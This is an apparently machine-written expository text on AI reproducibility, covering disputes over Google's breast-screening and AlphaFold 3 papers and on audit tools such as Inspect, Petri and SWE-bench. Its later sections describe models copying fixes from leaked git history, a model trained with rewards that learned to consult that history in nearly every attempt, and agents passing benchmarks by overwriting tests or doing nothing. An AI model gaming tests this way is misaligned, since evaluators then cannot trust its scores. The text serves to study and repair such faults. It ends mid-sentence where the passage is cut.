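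A proof's value depends on whether it proves the right statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to describe the program's surroundings. They work for a company that sells verification, but the limits of the 123 libraries' proofs support their argument. Those proofs concern programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs reach, and they do not cover larger inputs or versions compiled for the x86 processors in most servers. Work on x86 has begun. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering the complete run of one x86 program under Linux. Like Claude's proofs, it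 concerns the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions.

A more basic limit is that a program can finish normally and still give the wrong answer. A proof that a function never crashes would hold whether the function divided by 8 or by 7. It would also hold for Diffprivlib's average with too little noise, and for a back door that ran without causing a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

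Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In some libraries it had to repair the code before it could complete the proof, so the proof applies to the repaired version. Users benefit only once the maintainers accept the repair and the users install it. Outsiders can check part of the work because Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the statements it failed to prove, and the components readers must take on trust.

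To prove that a library's results are correct, someone would have to define "correct" for each function. OpenDP already does a version of this by hand. Its contributors supply a mathematical proof that a component protects privacy as promised, reviewers examine the proof together with the code, and users must turn on an option to use unvetted components. One developer whom Song and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone except researchers would read these proofs. That would matter much less if a machine checked the proofs, but people would still have to read the definitions of correctness.

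## Scientific papers on AI published without their code

A machine-checked proof is easy to trust because anyone can run the checker again. Scientific papers on AI often describe a model and report its results on a set of test cases without releasing the code or the weights, so referees and readers have to judge the results from the description. Two Google papers in *Nature* led to public disputes over whether a description is enough.

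### Google's breast-screening model

In January 2020, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al.) reported that a Google Health system could outperform human experts at predicting breast cancer from mammograms (breast X-rays). The system reduced false positives, in which a healthy woman tests positive, by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 on British data. Google did not release the training code because, the team said, it depended too heavily on the company's internal tools and hardware. The team also said the paper's supplement gave enough detail for others to repeat the work with public software libraries.

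Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in October 2020, and listed what was missing. The system had three neural networks, called the lesion, breast and case models. To retrain them, a reader would need their *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training.

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
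|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each adjustment to the weights | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
| Learning rate schedule | How that size changes during training | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimiser | Rule for calculating the adjustments | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Missing |
| Momentum | How far earlier adjustments carry over | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
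| Batch size | Number of examples per adjustment | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Epochs | Length of training | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

Half of the sixteen applicable entries were missing, as were the settings for *augmentation*, the random changes developers make to training images to give a model more variety. A reader could guess the values, but if the retrained model then did worse than Google's, the reader couldn't tell whether the original result or the guesses were wrong.

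The critics also suggested what Google could do if it had to keep some things private. It could publish the code, even if outsiders couldn't run it as it stood, with a small artificial dataset to show how the code worked. It could release the model's predictions alongside the correct answers, so that others could redo the statistics. Or it could let a few independent investigators examine the data.

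The Google team's reply appeared in the same issue. The American images belonged to a hospital system that had shared them only with Google, and the team had no right to pass them on. Researchers could apply for access to the British images, and another group had already published results based on them. The team said that most of the work built on programs Google had already released, and that much of the remaining code only moved data around and coordinated training on Google's own computers. The team was also unwilling to release the model, because attackers might extract information about patients from the weights and people might misuse the model, which regulators would probably class as an unapproved medical device. The team added that developing medical technology had to remain commercially sustainable.

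Google then published an addendum with the missing hyperparameters and more detail on augmentation, but did not release the code or the weights. The addendum rather supports the critics, because none of the reasons for secrecy applied to a learning rate. The team had left out some settings while trying to keep the paper readable for clinicians, and the referees had accepted the paper without them. Releasing the code would have disclosed such settings even if nobody noticed they were missing from the paper, because a training program can't run without a learning rate. Privacy is a good reason to withhold images and a plausible one to withhold weights, but training code need not contain any patient data. The reply did not take up the proposal to release the predictions.

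### AlphaFold 3 and *Nature*'s exception

AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of molecules bound together, such as a protein and a *ligand* (a smaller molecule, often a drug). DeepMind had released the code and weights of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, and many biologists had built on them. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, it included *pseudocode*, a step-by-step description of the algorithms written for people to read, but not the code needed to run them. DeepMind also offered a website where people could request predictions for non-commercial purposes, but it restricted which ligands they could enter.

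*Nature*'s written policy required authors to give referees, on request, any new code central to their claims. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who refereed the AlphaFold 3 paper, asked for the code repeatedly and did not get it. He and nine colleagues made this public in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). They pointed out that the website allowed ten predictions a day. At that rate, one user would need a month to run PoseBusters, a standard benchmark of 308 protein-ligand complexes. The website also restricted which ligands could be used, which ruled out new drug-like molecules. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They considered this level of disclosure appropriate for "an announcement on a company website" but not for a scientific paper.

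Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the policy is to make code available on reasonable request, but that *Nature* accepts exceptions after weighing many factors, including biosecurity and ethical problems. In such cases the journal looks for alternatives, such as giving referees pseudocode. She did not say in her statement which factor decided the AlphaFold 3 case. Biosecurity might justify withholding a program from the public, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from a referee who has agreed to confidentiality.

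Some readers of Retraction Watch thought the critics were ungrateful, since Google could have kept the whole system secret or charged for it. But DeepMind could have shared the work without publishing it in *Nature*. An opinion piece in Undark said DeepMind should have posted it on bioRxiv, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, until everything needed to reproduce the results was available.

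Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months. It released both on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), but on different terms. Anyone can download the source code, but its Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use, so it is not open-source in the usual sense. Researchers must request the weights through a form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, and Google grants access at its sole discretion. Only universities, public bodies, news organisations and other non-commercial organisations qualify. They may not pass the weights on or use the model's output to train a similar model, and each downloaded file contains an identifier that Google can trace to the applicant.

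These terms let a university group test the model on thousands of molecules. They exclude drug companies, which have large private collections of protein structures and a strong interest in knowing where the model fails. Google DeepMind describes the repository as containing the code for inference (running the finished model), so outsiders still could not repeat the training.

### What the rebuilt versions confirmed

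Several teams had started rebuilding AlphaFold3 without waiting for the code. One of them, the company Ligo, worked from the pseudocode and soon found three places where it looked wrong, which it described in *AlphaFold3 Open-Source Implementation*. In one part of the network, the order of operations meant that some of the last block's computation had no effect on the prediction. A formula for weighting errors during training gave values hundreds of times too large at the start, probably because of a typing mistake. The pseudocode also lacked *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train, though Ligo was least sure about this point.

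Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues made the same three changes when they built Boltz-1, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, 2024). Neither team could tell from the pseudocode whether the mistakes were in the description or in AlphaFold 3 itself. DeepMind's code now lets anyone check the order of operations and the residual connections, but not the error formula, which matters only in training.

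Skilled teams working from the published description rebuilt AlphaFold 3 and came close to its accuracy. Chai Discovery's Chai-1 placed 77% of ligands correctly on PoseBusters by its developers' count, against 76% for AlphaFold 3, according to *How have AlphaFold 3's predictions been validated?*, part of a course from the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI. Boltz-1's developers also reported accuracy on a par with the best commercial models, with about a quarter of the computing time used to train AlphaFold 3. These results make DeepMind's claims more believable but do not verify them, because both teams changed the design, and a different model can reach a similar score for different reasons.

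Tests of AlphaFold 3 itself gave more direct evidence, and some needed only the website. Elofsson entered its predictions in CASP16, a contest to predict structures that have not yet been made public, and reported in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (2025) that it did slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 could generate many more candidates. With the weights, others could run much larger comparisons. On FoldBench, a benchmark that excludes structures similar to the training data, AlphaFold 3 placed 64.9% of ligands correctly, nearly ten percentage points more than the runner-up, Boltz-1. It also did best on complexes of antibodies and their targets, but failed on more than half of them. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found that it was also generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at modelling how the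 immune system recognises its targets.

So DeepMind's central claim held up, but the copies matched the original less closely than their developers' first figures suggested. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold project's executive committee, attributed the gap to some important settings and tricks that are in neither AlphaFold 3's code nor its supplement and are known only to its creators. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* had reported in 2024 that a group under Mohammed AlQuraishi, who now heads the OpenFold3 team, was starting to reproduce the model from the pseudocode. OpenFold3 came out in October 2025, and some differences from AlphaFold 3 remained.

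### What a referee can check

The two disputes suggest how much each kind of material adds to a referee's powers.

| Authors supply | A referee can check | She has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether the method is plausible and the test suits the claim | That the program does what the text describes |
| Pseudocode | The logic of each step, such as a block whose work goes unused | That the real program follows it |
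| Runnable code | The exact settings, and whether the program works on a small example | The reported accuracy, unless she can train the model herself |
| Code and weights | The model's accuracy on cases of her own choice | What the model learned from |
| Code and data | Whether test cases overlap with training cases, and, with enough computing power, the whole result | That the data are correct |

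The rows are not a strict ranking. A referee could do very little with AlphaFold 3's weights but no code, and can sometimes do a lot with only a model's predictions. In 2023, a DeepMind team claimed in *Nature* to have discovered 2.2 million materials. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) recounts that two researchers who reviewed these materials found "scant evidence" of anything new or useful. They were judging the output, so access to the code would have added little.

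A referee who does get the code may not have the time, equipment or programming experience to use it. Referees usually work unpaid, and getting someone else's program to run can take days. Several schemes therefore treat running the code as a separate job from refereeing.

### Journals and conferences that examine code

At the *Journal of Open Source Software*, founded in 2016, referees review the software itself, and the accompanying paper is short. They follow a public checklist on GitHub, installing the package from its own instructions, trying the functions its authors advertise, and checking for a licence, documentation and tests. The authors fix problems during the review, and anyone can read the exchange. The journal published 111 papers in its first year and has published thousands since. Its scope excludes pre-trained machine-learning models, so its review can cover a training library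 but not a model trained with it.

CODECHECK, a scheme that Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen described in 2021, separates running a paper's code from judging its science. Authors list the figures and tables that their code should produce. A volunteer then runs the code, compares the output with the paper, and publishes a certificate recording the result. The volunteer does not look for mistakes in the method or repair the code. In 2020 Eglen checked CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London. The model had influenced Britain's decision to lock down, and many programmers had criticised its code. Most of Eglen's numbers came within 5% of the published ones. This countered the suspicion that nobody could reproduce the results, but did not test whether the model's assumptions about the epidemic were right.

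Conferences publish much of the research on machine learning and handle thousands of papers at a time. NeurIPS, one of the largest, started a reproducibility programme in 2019 under Joelle Pineau, who later co-signed the criticism of Google's breast-screening paper. Authors had to fill in a checklist covering details such as hyperparameters and computing equipment. The organisers encouraged but did not require them to submit code, and invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Such a checklist would probably have caught the gaps in the breast-screening paper. But the checklist did not show that the submitted code worked, because the organisers did not have anyone run all of it.

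### How often a rerun gives the published result

Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025). They gave up on eight because they could not get the data or the hardware. Of the other 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies with shared code and data, compared with 33% of those with only shared data. Badly documented or incomplete code was nearly as useful as good code, presumably because a reader can find settings in it that the paper leaves out. The sample is small, and researchers who share their code may be more careful, so sharing may not explain all of the difference.

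Getting old code to run is often the main difficulty. Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen reported in 2024 that they had used a script to try to rerun 15,817 Python notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) from biomedical papers. The script could install the required packages for 10,388. Of these, only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 gave the same results as before. A patient person would have got some of the failed notebooks to run. Most of the notebooks had nothing to do with AI, but AI code depends on the same fast-changing packages.

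Even with the right code, weights and settings, a rerun can give a different answer. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 on several kinds of processor. For each input, the program generates five candidate structures from a *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices, and returns the one it scores highest. Pazienza used 60 protein-ligand complexes with five seeds each, for 300 predictions. Moving from one generation of Google's AI chips to the next changed the top candidate in 18% of the predictions. On one Nvidia processor, just recompiling the program changed it in 7.3%.

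The cause is rounding. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders and with different precision. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two candidates with almost the same score.

Changing the processor does little harm for most users, because the structures barely differ. It turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, or the reverse, in fewer than 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% for a new seed. The change matters more for comparisons between models. The success rate of AlphaFold 3's final answer varied between processors by up to 6.7 percentage points on the 60 complexes, though by no more than 1.4 on a further 72. Chai-1's one-point lead on PoseBusters is therefore not evidence that it is the better model. Pazienza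 recommends that researchers report the processor they used and every candidate that nearly tied for first place. With higher-precision arithmetic, results from the five AI processors in the study agreed almost every time.

### Research built on Codex

Researchers can only rerun a study if the model it used is still available. In 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model that turned written requests into program code. (The company has since reused the name for a coding agent.) OpenAI published a paper and a set of 164 programming problems for testing such models, but kept the weights private and let people use Codex only through its own servers. According to *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026), nearly a hundred papers relied on Codex. In March 2023, OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would withdraw the model.

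The published papers still contained their prompts and results, and readers could check the arithmetic. But nobody could test whether a surprising answer would recur, or whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the conclusion. Anyone with a new method would have to compare it with old published scores, obtained under conditions that no one could now recreate.

After protests, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers who applied, so Blankvoort overstates slightly in writing that all these papers suddenly lost their reproducibility. But checking the papers now depended on a company that had no duty to the researchers. University groups that have downloaded AlphaFold 3 are better placed because the weights are on their own computers.

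Studies that use a company's model to grade other models' answers run the same risk. Once the company withdraws the model, other researchers can no longer grade new answers by the same standard. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models. Researchers can archive the weights of these models with the paper, though a small model may not be good enough for every task. If only a commercial model is good enough, saving every prompt and response at least lets readers examine what it produced.

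### Errors that every rerun repeats

Rerunning a study also repeats its mistakes, including unfair comparisons. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that reported that machine learning solved certain physics equations faster than established numerical methods. Sixty of the papers understated how well the established methods perform. They also cite an attempt to replicate seven papers on improving the reasoning of language models, in which the supposed gains came largely from scoring the unimproved models too low. Running the original code would reproduce those low scores.

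*Data leakage*, in which information about the test cases gets into training, is harder to spot. It makes a model do better on the test than it will on new cases. The analyst in scikit-learn's example made this mistake by using the test cases to help choose columns. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) collected evidence of leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. A CODECHECK volunteer could have certified any of these papers whose code ran, because rerunning the leaky procedure produces the numbers in the paper.

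Leakage can also occur when no test case is in the training data but many closely resemble training cases. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's molecules closely resemble ones the model has seen, and the model gets 80% of these right but only 20% of the others. Its score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, and rerunning the code will reproduce that score. But a chemist working on a drug unlike any in the training data should expect 20% accuracy.

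Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, looked for this effect in AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, another rebuilt version. They collected 2,600 protein-ligand structures released after the models' training data ended, and scored each on its similarity to the closest match in that data. The score multiplies the similarity of the protein's binding pocket by the similarity of the ligand's position in it, so a 90% pocket match and a 50% position match give 45 out of 100. All four models became markedly less accurate as the score fell. Even at low scores, they usually found the right pocket, but not the right position within it. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions.

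Earlier checks had missed much of this. DeepMind had filtered AlphaFold 3's test cases by comparing protein sequences and the chemical make-up of ligands separately. But two proteins can share less than 40% of their sequence, the usual limit, and still have nearly the same pocket and hold a ligand in the same way. This casts doubt on one reassuring result from FoldBench, where AlphaFold 3's success rate rose to 69% on proteins below that limit. In another experiment that EMBL-EBI describes, researchers altered the binding sites of proteins so that molecules such as ATP, which carries energy in cells, should no longer fit, but AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecules in those sites.

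Open code did help with a different fault. In nearly a quarter of the predictions from the four models, atoms of the ligand and the protein were impossibly close together. The Boltz team added a correction that solved most such cases, and other developers can adapt it. Neither the correction nor more training data reduced the memorisation. Boltz-2 was trained on almost two more years of structures, which included relatives of more of the test cases, but it did no better on the unfamiliar ones. Škrinjar and colleagues could measure this because the structures come from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the developers had stated when their training data ended.

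## Publishing the tools that test AI systems

The researchers who exposed AlphaFold 3's memorisation wrote their own program to compare its test cases with its training data, but most people who test AI systems use a program that someone else wrote. Such an audit tool puts questions to a system, marks the answers and calculates a score, and a mistake in it can make a model look better or worse than it is. Publishing the tool lets outsiders find the mistake, but it also lets developers see the test questions in advance.

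### One test run

Suppose the bank wants a language model to check whether loan applications are complete. The *task* is a set of 100 past applications, each paired with the correct answer, which is the name of the missing document or a dash if nothing is missing. The bank instructs the *model* to name the missing document. Each application is spread over several files, so the bank also gives the model a *tool*, a small program that opens a file on request. A *scorer* compares the model's answer with the correct one. The *log* records every instruction, file request, answer and mark, and the *report* reduces them to one number. The bank will use the model if it gets at least 75% right.

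Scorers often lowercase both answers and remove punctuation before comparing them, so that "Payslip." counts as "payslip". This also removes the dash that is the correct answer for a complete application, and a carelessly written scorer may accept anything as a match for the empty answer that remains. Suppose 20 of 100 applications are complete, and the model is right about 60 of the 80 incomplete ones but invents a missing document for all 20 complete ones. Its score should be 60%, but the report shows 80%, and the bank starts asking customers for documents they have already sent. The percentage alone doesn't reveal the error, but someone reading the log would probably notice it within minutes.

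Until October 2026, two scorers in Inspect, a widely used tool, gave full marks whenever tidying the correct answer left it empty, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026).

### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect under an open-source licence in May 2024 and still maintains it. To build a test, a user writes a short program that names a dataset, one or more *solvers* (the steps that lead to an answer) and a scorer. In the example in the *Inspect* documentation, the model reads short stories about people moving boots and sweaters between rooms and answers questions about who believes what. The solvers prompt the model to reason step by step, collect its answer, and then have it criticise and revise that answer. A language model marks the answers because they are free text.

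Inspect sends the questions to the model, runs any code the model writes in a *sandbox* (an isolated environment), and records everything in a log that the user can browse. The user can run the same test on another company's model by changing one word in the command. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes benchmark results, and the evaluation organisation METR use Inspect.

The institute published eleven versions of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026, and several of the repairs fixed errors that could affect test results. A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the options, so that the letter marked as correct belonged to a different answer. When a user tested two downloaded models at the same time, Inspect could generate answers for both with whichever model came first. Another repair stopped a model's commands from bypassing the log, which outside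 readers have to rely on. One of Inspect's own tests passed whatever the code did, until somebody corrected it.

Anyone can report a fault or propose a repair on the project's GitHub page, where the numbering of reports and proposals had passed 6,200 by the end of October. The changelog doesn't name who made each repair, so it doesn't show how much of this work outsiders do. According to the changelog, a change to the order in which Inspect sends text and images may alter users' scores when they repeat a test. A score therefore needs the Inspect version number beside it, as a scikit-learn result needs its version number.

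### Petri

With Inspect, someone still has to write the questions. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of that work too. A researcher describes a situation in a short *seed instruction*, for example that the tested model works for a firm and discovers a concealed loss. An auditor model then plays the users and makes up tool results, such as the contents of an email, over a conversation of many turns. A judge model scores and summarises the tested model's behaviour. In the first trial, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse.

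Petri's verdicts depend on the judgments of two models, the auditor and the judge. An outsider can read the instructions these models receive and rerun the audit with a different judge, but can't tell from the code why a judge scored one conversation as deceptive and another as merely tactful.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in research, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions a collaboration with OpenAI. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so the company no longer runs the project that tests its models.

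Petri's makers, not outsiders, produced the main repairs announced so far. The repairs address the risk that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is not a coding error. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the conversations more realistic. At the handover, Anthropic explained that Dish, an add-on to version 3.0, can run a test with the model's real system prompt and the real software that surrounds it in use. Anthropic has both for Claude, but an outsider who downloads Dish usually has neither and so has to run a less realistic test.

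### Which parts of an audit have tools

Earlier audit tools measured fairness. IBM released AI Fairness 360 in 2018, and Microsoft's Fairlearn followed. Both calculate figures such as the ratio between two groups' approval rates. If a bank approves 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. The calculation is easy to check, but it covers only the records and groups that the user supplies.

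In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) asked what auditors need beyond such calculations. They held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from technology companies, government agencies, newsrooms, universities and campaign groups. They also collected 390 tools, including checklists and databases as well as software, and sorted them into seven stages of an audit.

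| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find out which systems are in use and whom they may hurt | 43 |
| Standards | Decide what to measure a system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy, fairness and so on | 116 |
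| Audit communication | Explain the results to other people | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise a response to the harm | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. Nearly three quarters of the entries are standards or measurements. There are too few tools for finding harm at the start of an audit, for getting access to the system, and for getting somebody to act on the harm at the end. Inspect and Petri came out after the researchers had finished collecting tools, but both would go mainly under performance analysis, which already had plenty.

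About 78% of the tools were free and open-source, but that did little to help auditors get trustworthy data, which interviewees often said was difficult. One said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data." Companies had built three quarters of the tools for controlled access, and some required auditors to disclose in advance what they were looking for. Journalists who wrote their own programs to collect data from websites had more freedom, but the programs kept breaking. The interviewees all worked in North America or Europe, and the researchers recruited them largely through their own contacts, so auditors elsewhere may have different needs.

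### The answers in SWE-bench's project history

SWE-bench is a public benchmark that tests whether a model can fix real software. It uses 2,294 reported bugs from 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each bug, the model gets the report and a copy of the project from just before its programmers fixed the bug. The model passes if its fix satisfies the tests that came with the programmers' fix. Developers most often quote results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

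Git, the program these projects use to manage their code, stores every past version of a project. SWE-bench's set-up script downloaded a project with its whole history, restored the files to their state before the programmers' repair, and removed the link to the online original. But the repair was often still in the container (the packaged environment in which the model works), and a model could find it without an internet connection by asking Git for the complete history.

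An engineer at Epoch AI pointed this out in mid-2025, in a post about shrinking SWE-bench's containers to save disk space. He thought it was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but could become one with later models. The containers stayed as they were, and in September Jacob Kahn of Meta's research laboratory FAIR reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that models were already doing it. In one run, a model working on the testing program pytest found the later repair, wrote that the bug had already been fixed in a newer version, and applied the same change.

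SWE-bench's maintainers said they had believed their script was sufficient, and they published new containers without the later history. They estimated that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but they based this on a quick preliminary search because nobody could check old runs automatically.

In November, SWE-bench (2025) published a broader check, which was possible because all submitted answers are public. A script looked for answers that contained the programmers' repair word for word. On Verified, submissions matched on an average of 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500. The highest rate was 13%, apart from one submission at 78.7%. The submitters had apparently uploaded the wrong file, and the real figure was about 3%. A match does not prove copying, because many repairs are only a line or two long and two programmers may well write the same one. But the script would miss a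 copied repair if the model had changed a variable's name. The check therefore makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the number of results affected is still unknown.

The repair helped only people who used the new containers. IQuest-Coder-V1, a model, was released in January 2026 with a claimed score of 81.4%. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history. The fault also lasted longer in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that SWE-bench Multilingual's set-up code removed later history from Python projects but not from those in other languages. After a proper clean-up, none of eight models scored higher than before, and the largest drop was 8 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues,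 2026) reports that the leak raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, by up to 6.9 points. SWE-bench Pro's public containers still held the answers in October 2026, more than a year after Kahn's report.

Developers also use such containers for training, where the consequences can be worse than an inflated score. *Arctic-SWE (2026)* describes training a small model by rewarding it for successful repairs, with the later history left in place. At step 10, the model looked at that history in about 5% of its attempts. By step 200, it did so in 99%, because looking helped it earn the reward. In an earlier run, the clean-up that should have removed the later history did not happen, and the team noticed only after 240 steps. They now check that no later history remains instead of assuming that the clean-up command worked.

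### Other faults in benchmark code

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws on such experiences to provide the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools. One part covers whether a task can be solved only with the skill being tested (*task validity*), which was the failure in the SWE-bench history. Another covers whether a pass means that the agent did the task (*outcome validity*), which was the failure in the scorer that accepted any answer in place of a dash. A third part covers what a benchmark's developers disclose about its weaknesses.

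Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults of task validity, seven had faults of outcome validity, and none met every standard of disclosure. The researchers confirmed the faults by experiment:

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Doing nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | An agent that does nothing gets 38% |
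| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Loose text matching and an unchecked model as judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Using a computer | Websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

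On τ-bench, the agent that did nothing beat one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents attack websites, they removed an overestimate of 33 points. The researchers could find these faults because all the benchmarks were open, but most had been public and widely used for some time before anyone found them.

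A human reviewer has to work through the checklist for each benchmark, so two successors to it in 2026 gave the job to AI agents. Wang and colleagues, who described the IQuest-Coder case, wrote 30 yes-or-no questions about security and built an agent that looks for ways to cheat. The agent found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks open to cheating from almost all to under 10%.

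The other successor, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), was broader, using Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults, serious enough to make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. Mathematics had the lowest rate, at 13.2%. Tests of safety and alignment had the highest, at 42.2%, often because the marking was unreliable. These rates are estimates, since the model can make mistakes. In a comparison on one benchmark, an earlier Claude model found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had repaired independently, and human reviewers fully agreed with 8 of 11 further findings. Even if many of the flagged faults are false alarms, the tests people use to decide whether a model is safe appear to be among the least reliable.

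### What publication gains

Published tools make results comparable. Companies usually test their models with their own *harness*, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the output, and a better harness can raise the same model's score. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon, wrote an open harness and used it to test 38 models from seven families. They matched or exceeded 61 of 66 scores that the companies had published. Four of the five they couldn't reach were on SWE-bench Pro, where leaked answers make any score hard to interpret. They also found that lifting the limits on memory and time raised scores on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, by roughly 5 to 10%. A reader who doesn't know these settings can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a longer time limit.

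Publishing test tools also helps get their faults corrected, though the SWE-bench case shows that this can be slow. The fault was in a short script that anyone could read. One person noticed it and mentioned it in passing, but it was repaired only after someone else had caught models using it.

Publication also lets people without a laboratory's budget run audits. Running SWE-bench used to take days or many machines. A single engineer at Epoch AI reduced the containers for SWE-bench Verified from 189 to 30 gibibytes and made them free to use, after which the whole test took about an hour on one rented machine. Running the model still costs money, since a run used 100 to 150 million tokens (fragments of words), but a university group could afford that for many models.

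None of this helps an auditor who can't access the system. Auditors can use Inspect to query any model that a company offers through its servers, but that may not be the model the public gets, and companies choose who may test a model before release. Outsiders can't query a system like the bank's, so Inspect is useless to them unless the bank or a regulator gives them access.

### Training to the test

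A more serious objection is that a published test stops measuring what it used to. A developer may train a model on the questions, or on thousands of similar ones, until its score rises much faster than its skill. This can also happen by accident. SWE-bench's tasks come from popular public projects, so a model trained on GitHub data has probably seen many of the fixes, and cleaning the containers can't remove them from its weights. Models can often identify the faulty file from the bug report while seeing little or none of the code. In one comparison, they did up to 47 percentage points worse on projects in other programming languages, although part of that gap may reflect less training on those languages.

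Publishing Petri's scenarios could also let them end up in training data, and later models may then learn to recognise them as tests. Petri's developers have been trying to remove this weakness.

Some developers have responded by keeping the whole test private. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, prefers benchmarks built from code that was never public, such as its own CursorBench. It argues that agents can then use their normal tools without finding the answers. A private test is reasonable for Cursor's own decisions, but customers have to trust a vendor's scores on a test that the vendor wrote and nobody else can run.

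### Open programs with secret questions

The usual compromise is to publish the test program and some sample questions but keep the other questions secret. Outsiders can then check the scorer, the settings and the style of the questions, and developers can't train on the secret ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing both the data and the test program while taking precautions against leaks, and keeping some questions secret is one such precaution.

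Secret questions can also reveal training to the test. Suppose a model gets 80% on 400 public questions and 62% on 100 secret ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

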